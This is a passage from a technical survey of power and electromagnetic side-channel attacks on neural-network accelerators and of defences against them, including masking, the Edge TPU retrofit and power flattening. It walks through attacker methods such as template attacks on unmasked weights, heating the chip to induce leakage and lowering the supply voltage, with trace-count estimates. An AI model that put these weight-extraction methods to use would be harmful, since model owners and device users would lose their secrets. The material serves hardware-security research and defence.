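| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 → 7,248 | 2.85 → 2.94 million | 2.913 → 2.914 million |
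| Lookup tables | 20,296 → 55,508 | 1,833 → 9,833 | 1,833 → 5,635 |
| Flip-flops | 18,733 → 33,290 | 1,125 → 7,624 | 1,125 → 5,009 |
| Increase in cells × time | 5.2 times | 6.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Test for first-order leaks | CPA failed with 100,000 traces; sign bit leaked at 40,000 | TVLA passed with 2 million traces, except during input loading | TVLA passed with 2 million traces |

Dubey and colleagues note that BoMaNet's product of area and time is about 100 times MaskedNet's. Most of this gap already exists between the unprotected designs, because MaskedNet sums all of a neuron's products at once and BoMaNet adds them one at a time. The paper attributes the gap to BoMaNet's stronger masking, but relative to each unprotected design, full Boolean masking increases this product only slightly more than MaskedNet's partial protection does.

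ModuloNET has clearly lower overhead than BoMaNet, although its conversions and masked comparisons mean it needs more random bits per clock cycle (96 compared with 73). Dubey and colleagues also built a small convolutional version, in which masking increased the number of lookup tables by a factor of only 1.9, mainly because the unprotected version already contained a lot of control logic that doesn't need masking.

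The evidence for ModuloNET's security is better than the evidence for the earlier designs, but it has gaps. Dubey and colleagues proved most of its building blocks secure in the glitch-extended probing model. For the conversion circuits, they gave proofs only in the simpler model, which ignores glitches. They measured a reduced network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, running at 1.5 MHz, and tested one short stretch of the computation with 10 million traces. They didn't attempt a second-order attack like the one that defeated MaskedNet.

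### Beyond binary weights

Most accelerators use 8-bit or floating-point weights, which make even the linear part harder to mask. ModuloNET's security proof relies on a uniformly random number staying uniformly random when the chip multiplies it by +1 or −1, which isn't true of every weight. Modulo 256, a random share multiplied by 2 is always even, and one multiplied by 128 is always 0 or 128. A weight of zero turns both shares into zero in every run. If only the inputs were masked, the average power would still depend on such weights.

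One solution is to split the weights too. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, did this in software for ordinary processors. Their networks use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. When both the weight and the activation have two shares, one multiplication becomes four:

$$(w_0 + w_1)(x_0 + x_1) = w_0 x_0 + w_0 x_1 + w_1 x_0 + w_1 x_1$$

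Three shares would take nine multiplications. As with the AND gate, the program also has to add fresh randomness before it combines the products.

Fixed-point multiplication creates another problem, because the product has twice as many digits after the binary point and the chip has to cut off the extra ones. Cutting them off each share separately can give a badly wrong result. For example, the shares 88 and 198 represent 30, because their sum of 286 wraps around at 256. Dividing 30 by 4 and rounding down gives 7, but doing the same to each share gives 22 and 49, which add up to 71. The error of 64 is a quarter of the 256 lost in the wraparound. Athanasiou and colleagues adapted a solution from multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. They also rounded less often by masking a neuron's whole weighted sum as a single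 operation.

Splitting every weight normally takes at least one random number per weight, which is a lot for a small device. Athanasiou and colleagues report needing only a number that grows with the network's depth instead of its size. Their masked convolutional networks ran 2 to 3 times slower and their fully connected ones about 5 times slower, including the time to generate random numbers. Masking did not reduce accuracy.

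Floating-point numbers are even harder to mask. Modular arithmetic is exact, so the errors a mask introduces cancel when the shares are recombined. Floating-point arithmetic rounds every result, and adding a large random number to a small activation can destroy most of the activation's digits. Athanasiou and colleagues chose fixed-point numbers for this reason. Their method and ModuloNET therefore don't carry over directly to the FP16 and bfloat16 models that run on GPUs. Developers also can't add masking to a finished accelerator. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that masking requires extensive hardware changes, which rules it out for commercial chips such as Google's Edge TPU.

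### What happens when the chip loads its weights

The NC State designs mask the inputs and activations but store the weights unmasked. In ModuloNET, the circuit reads each unmasked weight from memory and uses it to determine whether to negate the two shares. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is "only an issue with template attacks, not DPA" (differential power analysis, the family of methods that includes CPA).

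This reasoning holds for CPA, which needs a signal that varies with the input, because loading a weight looks the same in every run.

But the leak stays constant while the random masks change from run to run, so averaging many runs removes the masks' effect and leaves the weight's contribution. An attacker with templates from a second device can exploit this without combining two shares, because the weight isn't split. The number of traces he needs therefore grows only in proportion to the noise variance, as on an unmasked chip. This would be much harder for an attacker who can't load weights of his own, since the average at any moment also includes everything else the chip does in that cycle.

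Neither the proof nor the measurements for ModuloNET rule out this attack. The proof assumes that the attacker can't observe the circuit that loads the pixel, the mask and the weight and turns them into shares. Dubey and colleagues also excluded template attacks. Their TVLA test compared fixed inputs with random ones but used the same weights in both groups, so any constant leakage from the weights canceled out. Detecting it would require comparing fixed weights with random ones.

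Each weight in a binarized network is one bit, so the leak from a single weight is probably small. An accelerator that moves many 8-bit weights at once would produce a stronger signal, but the attacker would have to separate the weights. The method of Athanasiou and colleagues makes it possible to store the weights in shares, which removes the direct leak if the chip draws new shares for every run. If the same shares stay in memory, an attacker can build templates for each share and add up the results.

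Inputs have a similar weak point before the chip masks them. BoMaNet's measurements showed a leak while it loaded the pixels, and Dubey and Aysu found one at the same stage in their later programmable design. They confirmed the cause by storing the masked shares in advance, which made the leak disappear from the test. This leak is of little use for extracting weights, but it is the most important one for an attacker who wants a user's photograph. The device could avoid it only by splitting the image into shares before sending it to the accelerator.

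## What masked accelerators cost and where they still leak

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET all ran on FPGAs, which are a poor guide to how much energy a masked design would use as a finished chip. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues at MIT built such a chip and described it in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power and Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* (2022). It measures 0.159 mm² in a 28-nanometer process and runs at 125 MHz on a 0.95 V supply. Its threshold implementation, a form of masking that stays secure despite glitches, made the accelerator 64% larger and raised its energy use 5.5 times.

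Energy may have grown so much more than area because one circuit can process several shares in turn, which repeats the work but takes little extra space. The chip also encrypts the weights, and encrypted weights take no more memory than plain ones. In a battery-powered product, energy is probably the bigger problem. If the accelerator used 10% of a camera's energy before masking, the added energy would raise the camera's total consumption by 45%.

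The defense held for more than two million traces. It also protects the user's inputs from horizontal power analysis, which combines many moments of a single trace. The NC State designs aim to protect only the weights.

A second team, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, protected a chip that computes inside its memory. Such a chip avoids moving each weight to a separate multiplier, but it can't hold a whole model at once and has to keep fetching weights from a larger memory. Bild, in *Keep It to Yourself*, describes three protections:

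- The chip splits the data in the computing memory into random shares.
- It encrypts everything that travels between the two memories, so a probe on the connection picks up only scrambled data.
- It derives the encryption key from tiny manufacturing differences, which makes the key practically impossible to clone.

The team reconstructed hidden data from an unprotected chip after about 5,000 attempts (presumably traces), but failed on the protected chip even after millions. Bild calls the loss of speed and efficiency modest and mentions a larger, more expensive chip, but gives no figures.

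### Cheaper and more flexible designs on FPGAs

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* replaces BoMaNet's 100-cycle masked adder with a 31-cycle Kogge–Stone adder like ModuloNET's. This lowers the area-delay product from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unprotected design. (Area here is measured mainly in lookup tables, which probably explains why 5.4 is lower than the 6.1 given for BoMaNet earlier.) The improvement is modest because BoMaNet already interleaved neurons to keep its slow adder busy.

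The same paper goes further by replacing the masked AND gates in the adder with masked five-input lookup tables. This halves the area-delay product again, but a first-order leak appears after 270,000 traces. An attacker recording 17 traces per second, roughly the rate in the BarraCUDA experiment, could collect that many in less than five hours.

Each of these circuits is built for a single network. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues instead attached a masked coprocessor to a small processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. A developer describes the network layer by layer in C, and five new instructions send work to the coprocessor. Including the processor, the system needs 4,797 lookup tables and 3,981 flip-flops, fewer than ModuloNET.

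The developer can switch masking on or off for each layer. The coprocessor has two accumulators, one per share. With masking off, it splits each sum between them and finishes in about half the time. A binarized network with 64 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 4,997 cycles without masking and 10,150 with it.

Selective masking suits a company that takes most layers from a public model and retrains only a few. But an unmasked layer works on the real outputs of the layer before it, and those outputs depend on the earlier layer's weights. When Dubey and colleagues attacked the unmasked mode, they targeted this kind of value, the result of the activation function, and recovered weights after 6,000 traces. They left only eight pixels nonzero, so they had only 256 combinations of binary weights to test. The same attack failed on the masked mode with a million traces. A developer who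 wants to protect one layer may therefore also have to mask the next, even if that layer's weights are public.

For 8-bit networks, Dubey and colleagues propose a masked ReLU. The circuit converts the total into Boolean shares, inverts the sign bit, and combines it with every other bit in masked AND gates, so a negative total becomes zero. Binarized networks need only the sign, so this step adds overhead for wider formats.

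Another FPGA design shows that hardware masking can work beyond binary weights, in networks that calculate with fixed-point numbers. Its designers adapted an existing arithmetic masking scheme, corrected it to prevent wrong results, and showed that the individual modules are secure even when glitches occur. A t-test on two million measurements found no leak. The accelerator is up to 38 times faster than masked software and has about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked hardware.

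### Adding protection to a closed chip

None of this helps the owner of a chip already on the market. Google's Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit models made of a fixed set of operations, and its programs can't contain "if" statements. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues protect it by changing the model instead. They train several versions of each layer's weights and pick one version of each layer at random for every run, rather than splitting numbers into shares.

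The versions have to work in any combination, so training goes as follows:

1. The developer creates $V$ versions of every layer, each with different starting weights.
2. For each small batch of training data, the software picks one version of each layer at random and runs the data through that combination.
3. It updates only the versions it picked. An extra term in the training objective pushes the versions of a layer apart. (The formula as printed would reward similar versions, presumably because of a sign convention.)

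With two versions of each layer, a ten-layer network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

To choose among three versions $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ without an "if", the chip calculates $0 \cdot X + 1 \cdot Y + 0 \cdot Z$, with the 1 in a random position. This doesn't work for convolutional layers, because the TPU's compiler requires their weights to be constant. For those layers, the chip runs the convolution with all the versions, in random order, and then keeps one of the results.

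How much this helps can be estimated from the earlier rule of thumb. An attacker who looks for one version's weight with CPA makes useful predictions only for the runs that use that version, or one in $V$. If the versions leak independently, the correlation drops from $\rho$ to $\rho/V$, so he needs

$$n \approx \frac{28\,V^2}{\rho^2}$$

With two versions, an attacker needs four times as many traces, and with eight, 64 times as many. The gain should be smaller in convolutional layers, because every version runs every time. An attacker who adds up the measurements from all $V$ possible moments always includes the right one, along with more noise, and needs only about $V$ times as many traces. Recovering one version of each layer is also enough to make a working copy of the model.

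Kurian and colleagues measured the effect with TVLA, using the usual threshold of 4.5 for $t$. In a small network for handwritten digits, two versions reduced the peak $t$ in the second layer from 312 to 101, using 100,000 traces. Since $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, a leak of this size would still cross the threshold after about 200 traces.

With eight versions trained to be very different, the results came much closer to the threshold of 4.5. Most points in the second layer stayed below it, although the peak was still slightly above. But this test used only 20,000 traces. With 100,000, any real difference would produce a value about 2.2 times as high, so more points would probably fail.

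With two versions, the first layer's peak hardly fell, from 155 to 152, and with eight very different versions it was still 42. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the inputs, which the defense doesn't disguise. The test can't separate that leakage from leakage of the weights, so it is unclear how well the defense hides the first layer's weights. This gap matters because attackers start with the first layer, where they know the inputs.

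The defense also slows the chip down. The digit network took 2.2 milliseconds without protection, 7.5 with two versions and 11.3 with eight. EfficientNet, a much larger image network, went from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds even though only its first two layers had extra versions. Most of the slowdown appears with the first extra version, although Kurian and colleagues describe it as proportional to the number of versions. Much of it therefore seems to come from the selection steps, which should take less time on chips that support conditional operations. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

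### Comparing the prices

The table gives costs relative to each unprotected design unless it says otherwise. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Design | Platform | Network | What is masked | Area | Energy | Latency | Traces tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT threshold chip | 28 nm chip | – | Computation on weights and inputs | 1.64× | 5.5× | – | More than 2 million |
| BoMaNet with faster adder | FPGA | Fully connected, binary weights | Inputs and intermediate results | 4.7× (area × delay) | – | Adder takes 31 cycles instead of 100 | Millions |
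| RISC-V coprocessor | FPGA | Fully connected, binary weights | Inputs and intermediate results, by layer | 8,778 logic cells in total | – | 2.03× | 1 million |
| Fixed-point accelerator | FPGA | Feed-forward, fixed-point | Computation in arithmetic shares | – | – | Up to 38 times faster than masked software | 2 million |
| MIT in-memory chip | Custom chip | – | Data in the computing memory | Larger | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Millions |
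| Edge TPU retrofit | Google Edge TPU | Three image networks | Nothing; random weight versions | No new hardware; model 1.04–4.33× larger | – | 2.6–5.6× | 20,000–100,000 |

Most of the area figures can't be compared. The 1.64 is for silicon area, while the 4.7 is mainly based on lookup tables and also includes delay. The overhead also looks lower for a design with a lot of memory or control logic, which often need little masking.

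The coprocessor's latency ratio compares masking with a mode that uses both accumulators for one sum. Against an ordinary single-accumulator design, masking would seem to add almost no time. Dubey and colleagues estimated the cycles each design would need for the same network, with 784 inputs and 512 hidden neurons: about 467,000 for the coprocessor, 410,000 for ModuloNET, and 19.7 million for masked software on a microcontroller. They caution that exact comparisons are still difficult because the platforms and degrees of parallelism differ.

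Trace counts are easy to misread, because two million traces from a quiet test board are a much harder test than two million from a noisy chip. The Edge TPU count also means something different from the others, because the retrofitted models still leaked with the number of traces shown, while the FPGA designs passed except where they loaded their inputs.

### Attacks that combine the shares

An attacker who combines two shares can still break a design that passes a first-order test. A second-order attack on MaskedNet succeeded after about 3,700 traces. Its designers responded in part by processing the neurons in random order. With this added to Boolean masking, a second-order attack failed even with three million traces. A third share gives more general protection but adds more overhead.

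Second-order attacks usually combine two chosen points of the trace with a fixed formula, but a profiled attack can use every point at which a share leaks. Suppose each of the two shares leaks at $m$ moments with independent noise. Averaging these moments before combining the shares reduces the relative noise $N$ to $N/m$, so the earlier estimate for two shares becomes

$$n \approx 28\left(1 + \frac{N}{m}\right)^2$$

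For $N$ = 100, averaging over ten moments when the same shares are in use reduces the number of traces an attacker needs from about 286,000 to 3,400. Neural networks may offer many more than ten such moments. ModuloNET, for example, stores each hidden activation as two shares and reuses them for all 1,024 neurons of the next layer. A designer could prevent this averaging by drawing new shares between uses, but that would take many more random numbers.

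This estimate optimistically assumes that the attacker can find all these moments and that the rest of the chip behaves like independent noise. Published measurements of such an attack on a masked neural-network accelerator seem scarce. The designers have mostly excluded profiled attacks from what they claim to prevent. The coprocessor's design does assume that the device runs only authenticated programs, so an attacker would need an unlocked device, or a way around that check, to load known weights onto a second copy.

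### Heating the chip through its inputs

Masking also relies on the current drawn by one share not affecting the current drawn by the other. On a real chip, both shares use the same power supply, and activity in one circuit slightly changes the voltage at the next. Write a secret bit as $s = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random signs that serve as the shares. A small interaction between the shares adds a third term to the measurement:

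$$L = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1 x_2 + \text{noise}$$

The first two terms average to zero over many runs, but the third averages to $c \cdot s$ and reveals the secret without a second-order attack.

Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *Bake It Till You Make It*, increased this interaction by heating the chip. They wrote alternating patterns of zeros and ones into the memory that stores input images, and the constant bit flips warmed the chip without a heater. Anyone who can send images to an accelerator could in principle do the same.

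The target was ModuloNET, which the researchers rebuilt on an FPGA from its published description because the original design wasn't available. Their first version leaked within 100,000 traces even at normal temperature. A verification tool traced the leak to the circuit that converts Boolean shares into arithmetic ones. This circuit pads each one-bit share with random bits, and it must do so before writing the share to memory, because padding afterwards leaves a point where a glitch can expose the secret. It is one of the circuits that ModuloNET's designers had proved secure only in the model that ignores glitches. The designers had measured no leak in their own version, though, so it may have differed from the rebuilt one in some detail.

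With the padding moved, Mehta and colleagues found no first-order leak in two million traces. They then switched on the alternating patterns. The chip's temperature peaked at 72.9 °C, compared with 42.1 °C for ordinary images, and settled after about 20 minutes. In another two million traces, the test statistic crossed the threshold at some points, and they used the leak to extract secret weights. The temperature was within the chip's permitted range, so a heat alarm wouldn't have gone off.

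Heat changes how quickly signals pass through gates and therefore which glitches occur. The measured delay of a single flip-flop fell from 793 to 783 picoseconds when the surrounding air warmed from 25 to 61.5 °C. The design also leaked in a climate chamber, so heat alone can cause leakage.

Mehta and colleagues made the attack easier by adding 120 separate memory blocks and flipping those instead of the input memory. The input memory had to hold the test's fixed and random images, so it couldn't hold the alternating patterns at the same time. They argue that the extra blocks are fair because they had shrunk the network to 100 inputs, and a full-size one would have more memory to flip. They measured the temperatures on a different board because the one used for the power traces had no sensor.

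Heating matters most on noisy devices. By the formula above, an attacker exploiting the heating interaction needs about $28(2+N)/c^2$ traces, which grows linearly with the noise $N$, while the number needed for a second-order attack on two shares grows with $N^2$. If $c$ were 0.05, the second-order attack would take fewer traces up to a noise level of about 400. Above that, the heating interaction would be easier to exploit.

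Designers can reduce the interaction by keeping the shares apart on the chip or processing them at different times. They should also test at high temperatures. Mehta and colleagues cite De Cnudde and colleagues, who showed that supply voltage, clock frequency and circuit size also affect whether a correctly masked circuit leaks. A test at room temperature and low speed, like many of those in the table, therefore doesn't show how an accelerator will behave under full load.

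### What a masked floating-point array would take

Large models run on arrays of thousands of multipliers, which often work in floating point. Splitting each weight and each input into two shares turns every multiplication into four, so a 128×128 array would need 65,536 multipliers instead of 16,384, or take four times as long.

For integers, the rest is manageable because the hardware can mask each column's sum as a single operation, which takes one fresh random number per sum instead of one per product. With 32-bit sums, 128 columns would use 4,096 random bits per clock cycle, compared with 96 in ModuloNET. Splitting the inputs and weights would require additional random bits.

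Masking floating point adds far more overhead than masking integer arithmetic because the circuit must align two numbers before adding them, and the size of the shift depends on the secret data. Shifting a 24-bit fraction by any distance takes five layers of 24 switches, and each switch needs a masked AND gate with its own random bit. The circuit shifts once before the addition and once after, which takes 240 random bits. For 16,384 elements, that is almost four million random bits per clock cycle, not counting the addition itself or the exponent comparison. This rough count assumes a conventional adder in every element, and a design built around masking might need fewer. Converting the model to integers would avoid most of this overhead.

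Two shares might protect a large integer array very well. The earlier estimate for an unmasked 128×128 array, with independent elements measured together, was about 460,000 traces. By the same simple model, two shares would raise this to 7.5 billion, which would take 14 years to collect at 17 traces per second. Using a small probe over a few elements or averaging over repeated uses of the same shares would greatly reduce that number.

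Nobody seems to have built a masked array on this scale, in integers or floating point. BoMaNet, ModuloNET and the coprocessor add about one product per clock cycle. According to Dubey and colleagues, an earlier masked chip, apparently the MIT threshold design, adds eight per cycle. MaskedNet works on many products at once, but its binary weights need no multipliers.

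## Flattening the power draw

Power flattening tries to keep the current the same whatever the data is, whereas masking randomizes the data so that the current reveals nothing useful. Flattening needs no random numbers and doesn't change the data or the arithmetic, so in principle it suits floating-point formats, which are very hard to mask.

Designers can flatten the current in three ways. Balanced logic makes the gates switch equally in every clock cycle. Compensation keeps ordinary gates and adds dummy activity to bring the total up to a fixed level. Supply-side circuits sit between the chip and its power supply and stop the variation from reaching the outside. Researchers have developed and tested most of these techniques on circuits for the AES cipher, which are tiny compared with an AI accelerator.

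### Two wires for every bit

An ordinary wire draws charge from the supply only when it rises from 0 to 1. Dual-rail precharge logic uses two wires for each bit, one for its value and one for the opposite. In the first half of each clock cycle, the circuit sets both wires to 0. In the second half, exactly one of them rises, depending on the bit. If the two wires have the same capacitance, the circuit draws the same energy for a 0 as for a 1.

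Wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL) achieves this with ordinary gates. An AND gate becomes a pair of gates, with these outputs:

$$q = a \text{ AND } b, \qquad \bar q = \bar a \text{ OR } \bar b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the AND gate gives 0 and the OR gate gives 1, and each of the other three input combinations also produces exactly one 1. If all four input wires are 0, both outputs are 0, so the zeros of the first half-cycle spread from gate to gate in a wave. The designer inverts a bit by swapping its two wires. During the second half-cycle, wires only rise, so the circuit has no glitches.

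Sense amplifier based logic (SABL) uses custom gates that also charge the same internal capacitances in every cycle. This improves the balance, but engineers have to design the gates for each manufacturing process.

Dubey and colleagues point out that pairs of complementary wires still leak unless both wires are set to 0 in every cycle. Without this step, neither wire switches when a bit stays the same and both switch when it changes, so their activity follows the changes at the inputs.

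Dual-rail logic uses much more energy than ordinary logic because it switches more often. An ordinary wire carrying random bits rises in one cycle out of four, when a 0 is followed by a 1, while a dual-rail pair has a rise in every cycle. The additional gates add to this fourfold increase. *R-STELLAR* (Ghosh, Seo and colleagues, 2024) puts the overhead of such logic styles at more than double in both area and power. The overhead could be larger for an AI accelerator, because many activations are zero and ordinary multipliers save energy on them, while a dual-rail multiplier draws as much for 0 × 0 as for any other product. Keeping zero gating would save that energy, but the resulting low-power cycles would again reveal the zeros.

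The two wires of a pair are also never perfectly equal. If their capacitances differ by 5%, a 0 and a 1 differ by 5% of the energy of one rise. In ordinary logic, they differ by the full energy, because the wire either rises or doesn't. The signal is therefore 20 times weaker, and an attacker needs about 400 times as many traces if measurement noise is the main obstacle. The attacker also needs a new leakage model, because the wire with more capacitance may represent 1 in one pair and 0 in the next, so counting ones or flipped bits no longer predicts the total energy. The alternatives are to attack one bit at a time or to learn the differences from a second device.

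Timing causes a smaller leak. The OR gate's output can rise as soon as one of its inputs does, while the AND gate's output rises only after both of its inputs have risen. Even if the circuit draws the same total charge every cycle, when it draws that charge can depend on the data.

On an FPGA, the designer has little control over the length of individual wires, so it is hard to match them well. This may explain why MaskedNet's dual-rail circuit for the sign bit still leaked. That circuit seems to be the only published use of balanced logic in a neural-network accelerator.

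### Filling up to a fixed level

In 2004, Muresan and Gebotys proposed a method they called current flattening. The software version adds instructions to even out the current a program draws, while the hardware version adds a circuit that draws enough extra current to bring the total up to a fixed level.

A simple way to flatten the power draw of an accelerator's 18-bit accumulator would be to add a dummy register. If the real register flips $h$ bits, the dummy flips $18 - h$, so the total is always 18. With random data, the real register flips nine bits on average, so flattening doubles the average switching. The circuit also has to compute $h$ in time to drive the dummy register, and the gates that count the flipped bits draw current that depends on the data.

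A circuit that measures the current instead of predicting it doesn't have to count anything, but it reacts late. A GPU running at 920 MHz starts a new clock cycle every 1.1 nanoseconds. If the correction takes 5 nanoseconds, it arrives while the chip is working on later multiplications. The average power draw over many cycles is flat, but single cycles still leak, and the late correction repeats each leak in inverted form.

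Flattening uses more energy the further the fixed level lies above the average. If an array draws 60 units of power on average and 100 at its peak, holding it constantly at 100 uses 1.67 times the energy. Flattening also cancels any saving from zero gating, because the compensation burns the power that the idle multipliers save. If the cooling can remove only 60 units, the chip has to slow down to about 60% of its speed.

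A lower level would save energy, but the current would still vary whenever it rose above that level. This might be acceptable if the variations are small. Suppose 16,384 processing elements each draw 60 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If they vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of $20 \cdot \sqrt{16{,}384} = 2{,}560$ units, or 0.26% of the average. Setting the level six standard deviations above the average would use only 1.6% more power, and would hide the small differences from one cycle to the next that attackers use to extract weights. Flattening takes much more power when it must also hide the difference between a busy layer and a quiet one, or between working and idling.

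There are two problems with the low estimate. First, to make these fluctuations ten times smaller, the compensation would have to be within about 0.03% of the total current of its target in every cycle. Second, the attacker may be able to choose unusual inputs. Setting three of every four inputs to zero, as in BarraCUDA, would presumably make the array far less active than the designer had planned for. The compensation circuit would then need enough dummy activity to replace most of the array's normal work.

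One published AI accelerator, described in *Voltage Scaling-Agnostic Counteraction of Side-Channel Neural Net Reverse Engineering* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), combines compensation with shuffling, which randomizes the order of the multiplications. Lee and colleagues explain that a regression model estimates the static and dynamic power of the processing elements, and the compensation uses this estimate to keep the total constant. Judging by the title, the defense appears to keep working when the supply voltage changes. This matters because dynamic power grows with the square of the voltage and static power doesn't, so dummy activity tuned for one voltage would be wrong at another.

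Lee and colleagues count this accelerator among the designs that need about twice the area and power of an unprotected one, or more, to run at the same speed. The accelerator combines two defenses, so its overhead is a poor guide to how much area and power compensation alone would add.

### A current source between the chip and its supply

Supply-side circuits flatten the power draw without changing the chip's logic. In the switched-capacitor current equalizer, three capacitors take turns powering the cipher circuit, which never connects directly to the outside supply. The charge the cipher circuit draws depends on the data, but the equalizer brings each capacitor to the same voltage before recharging it, so the supply delivers the same charge every time. The voltage sags as a capacitor empties, and the cipher circuit loses half its speed.

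Other designs use a voltage regulator on the chip. An ordinary regulator isn't enough, because it follows the load. Ghosh and colleagues note that a digital regulator leaks information by adjusting to the current that the cipher circuit draws at each instant. Designers have therefore added randomness to the regulator's behavior.

Signature attenuation works better. It feeds the chip from a current source, which delivers nearly the same current whatever the voltage at its output. A capacitor next to the cipher circuit supplies the fast variations in current, and a bleed path drains what the circuit doesn't use. Das, Maity and colleagues (2017), in *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection*, reduced the data-dependent part of the current 400-fold with a related regulator. They could then hide the remaining signal with a small amount of added noise, using a tenth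 of the power that noise alone would have required. They report that the key stayed secret after 50,000 encryptions, which is a short test by later standards.

Ghosh and colleagues compare several such circuits, all protecting AES:

| Circuit | Extra area | Extra power | Speed lost | Traces in correlation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched-capacitor equalizer (2009) | 33% | 20% | 50% | More than 10 million |
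| Integrated buck regulator (2017) | 1% | 5% | 3.3% | More than 100,000 |
| Randomized digital regulator (2020) | 36.9% | 32% | 10.4% | 8 million |
| Analog current source, STELLAR (2020) | 36.7% | 49.8% | None | More than 1 billion |
| Digital current source, R-STELLAR (2024) | 35% | 50% | None | More than 200 million |

"More than" means that the attack hadn't succeeded when the test ended. The 1% for the buck regulator leaves out the regulator itself and its capacitors, so the low figure isn't a good reason to choose that design.

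R-STELLAR replaces STELLAR's analog current source with one built from standard digital parts, which makes the design easier to move to a new manufacturing process. The attack recovered the key from an unprotected AES circuit after 2,300 traces, but failed with 200 million traces when the circuit was protected by R-STELLAR.

In simulation, the circuit weakened the signal 343-fold. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the attenuation, so this simple rule predicts success at about 270 million traces (2,300 × 343²). The test stopped at 200 million, but Ghosh and colleagues averaged recordings in groups of 1,000, and it is unclear whether that figure counts recordings or averages. The leakage test TVLA did detect a difference, after 5 million power traces and 2.5 million electromagnetic ones.

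### Lowering the voltage

The same team found that an attacker can weaken its defense by slightly lowering the supply voltage. A transistor works as a current source only while there is enough voltage across it. With less, it starts to behave more like a resistor, and the current through it again depends on what the cipher circuit is doing.

R-STELLAR's slow feedback loop makes this possible. The current source consists of many identical slices, and the loop switches them on or off to match the average demand. Suppose the cipher circuit needs 15 units of current, and 15 slices deliver one unit each. After the voltage drop, each slice delivers only three quarters of a unit, so the loop turns on 20 of them. The circuit runs normally again, but the slices no longer hide its activity. The attack recovered the key after 105,000 traces instead of more than 200 million.

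Ghosh and colleagues added a detector that compares the internal voltage with two thirds of the external one. It raises an alarm within 0.8 milliseconds, while 105,000 encryptions take at least 73.5 milliseconds. The detector should work if the alarm makes the chip lock itself. If the attacker can restart the chip instead, he might collect about 1,100 traces before each alarm and reach 105,000 with fewer than a hundred restarts, though the control loop would take up part of each window. The owner of an edge device is well placed to try this because he controls its power supply.

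### From a cipher circuit to an accelerator

Nobody seems to have published a current source of this kind for an AI accelerator, and scaling one up would be difficult. R-STELLAR takes in 1.2 V and supplies the AES circuit with 0.8 V. The same current flows through the current source and the circuit, so the total power is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times what the circuit uses, and the current source turns the difference into heat. The extra heat is negligible for a circuit that uses 275 microwatts, but an A100 drawing 398 W would need another 199 W. The current source would also have to carry roughly 500 amperes (at 0.8 V) instead of about a third of a milliampere.

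Attenuation may also achieve less on a highly parallel chip. The usual rule is that, if the noise stays the same, making the signal ten times weaker multiplies the traces an attacker needs by a hundred. The ten days of recording in the BarraCUDA attack on the Jetson Nano would then become almost three years. On a large array, however, much of the noise comes from the other processing elements, and a supply-side circuit weakens that noise as much as it weakens the target's signal.

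The earlier estimate for an array of $P$ independent elements with electronic noise $N$ was about $28(P + N)$ traces. Weakening the chip's whole signal by a factor of $A$ changes this to

$$n \approx 28\,(P + A^2 N)$$

The table shows what a tenfold attenuation does for a 128×128 array, where $P$ = 16,384:

| Electronic noise $N$ | Traces without attenuation | Traces with tenfold attenuation | Increase |
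|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460,000 | 740,000 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 28 million | 2.8 billion | 98 times |

Tenfold attenuation therefore helps very little against an attacker with a clean measurement, but gives almost the full hundredfold benefit against one whose measurement is already noisy. Attenuation by a factor of several hundred, as in R-STELLAR, would help against both.

### What a probe sees behind a flat supply

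Even when the supply current is constant, charge behind the current source still moves between the local capacitor and the logic in a pattern that depends on the data. This movement creates a magnetic field that a small probe over that part of the chip may pick up. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the large capacitors of an integrated buck regulator can also radiate information useful to an attacker. Their designs keep the sensitive wiring in the lower metal layers, where it radiates less.

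R-STELLAR was also tested with a magnetic probe, and no key was found in 200 million traces. But the probe was 10 mm across and the whole chip measured 1 mm². A probe that large picks up the chip's combined field and can't separate one part from another, so the test is weak evidence of protection against an attacker with a much finer probe.

Distance matters for the other kinds of flattening too. A wire's field weakens with distance, so a probe can barely distinguish two sources that are much closer to each other than to the probe. The two wires of a dual-rail pair might be 1 micrometer apart, and at a probe 100 micrometers above them, their fields would differ by roughly 1%. But if a dummy circuit balances a multiplier from a millimeter away, a probe placed above the multiplier can receive very little from the dummy. Compensation therefore has to sit next to the circuit it balances, ideally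 inside every processing element.

A co-tenant on a shared FPGA has a similar advantage. Their voltage sensor shares the victim's internal power supply, so flattening the current outside the chip doesn't affect its readings. The sensor might even pick up a stronger signal in a design like the switched-capacitor equalizer, where the internal voltage sags more than usual.

### Power smoothing in AI data centers

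Data centers have begun to flatten their power draw because AI training can make it swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts, a problem unrelated to secrecy. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that the swings are so large because tens of thousands of GPUs compute at the same time, then stop at the same time to exchange results. Each GPU's power swings between nearly its maximum and nearly idle, about once a second or more slowly.

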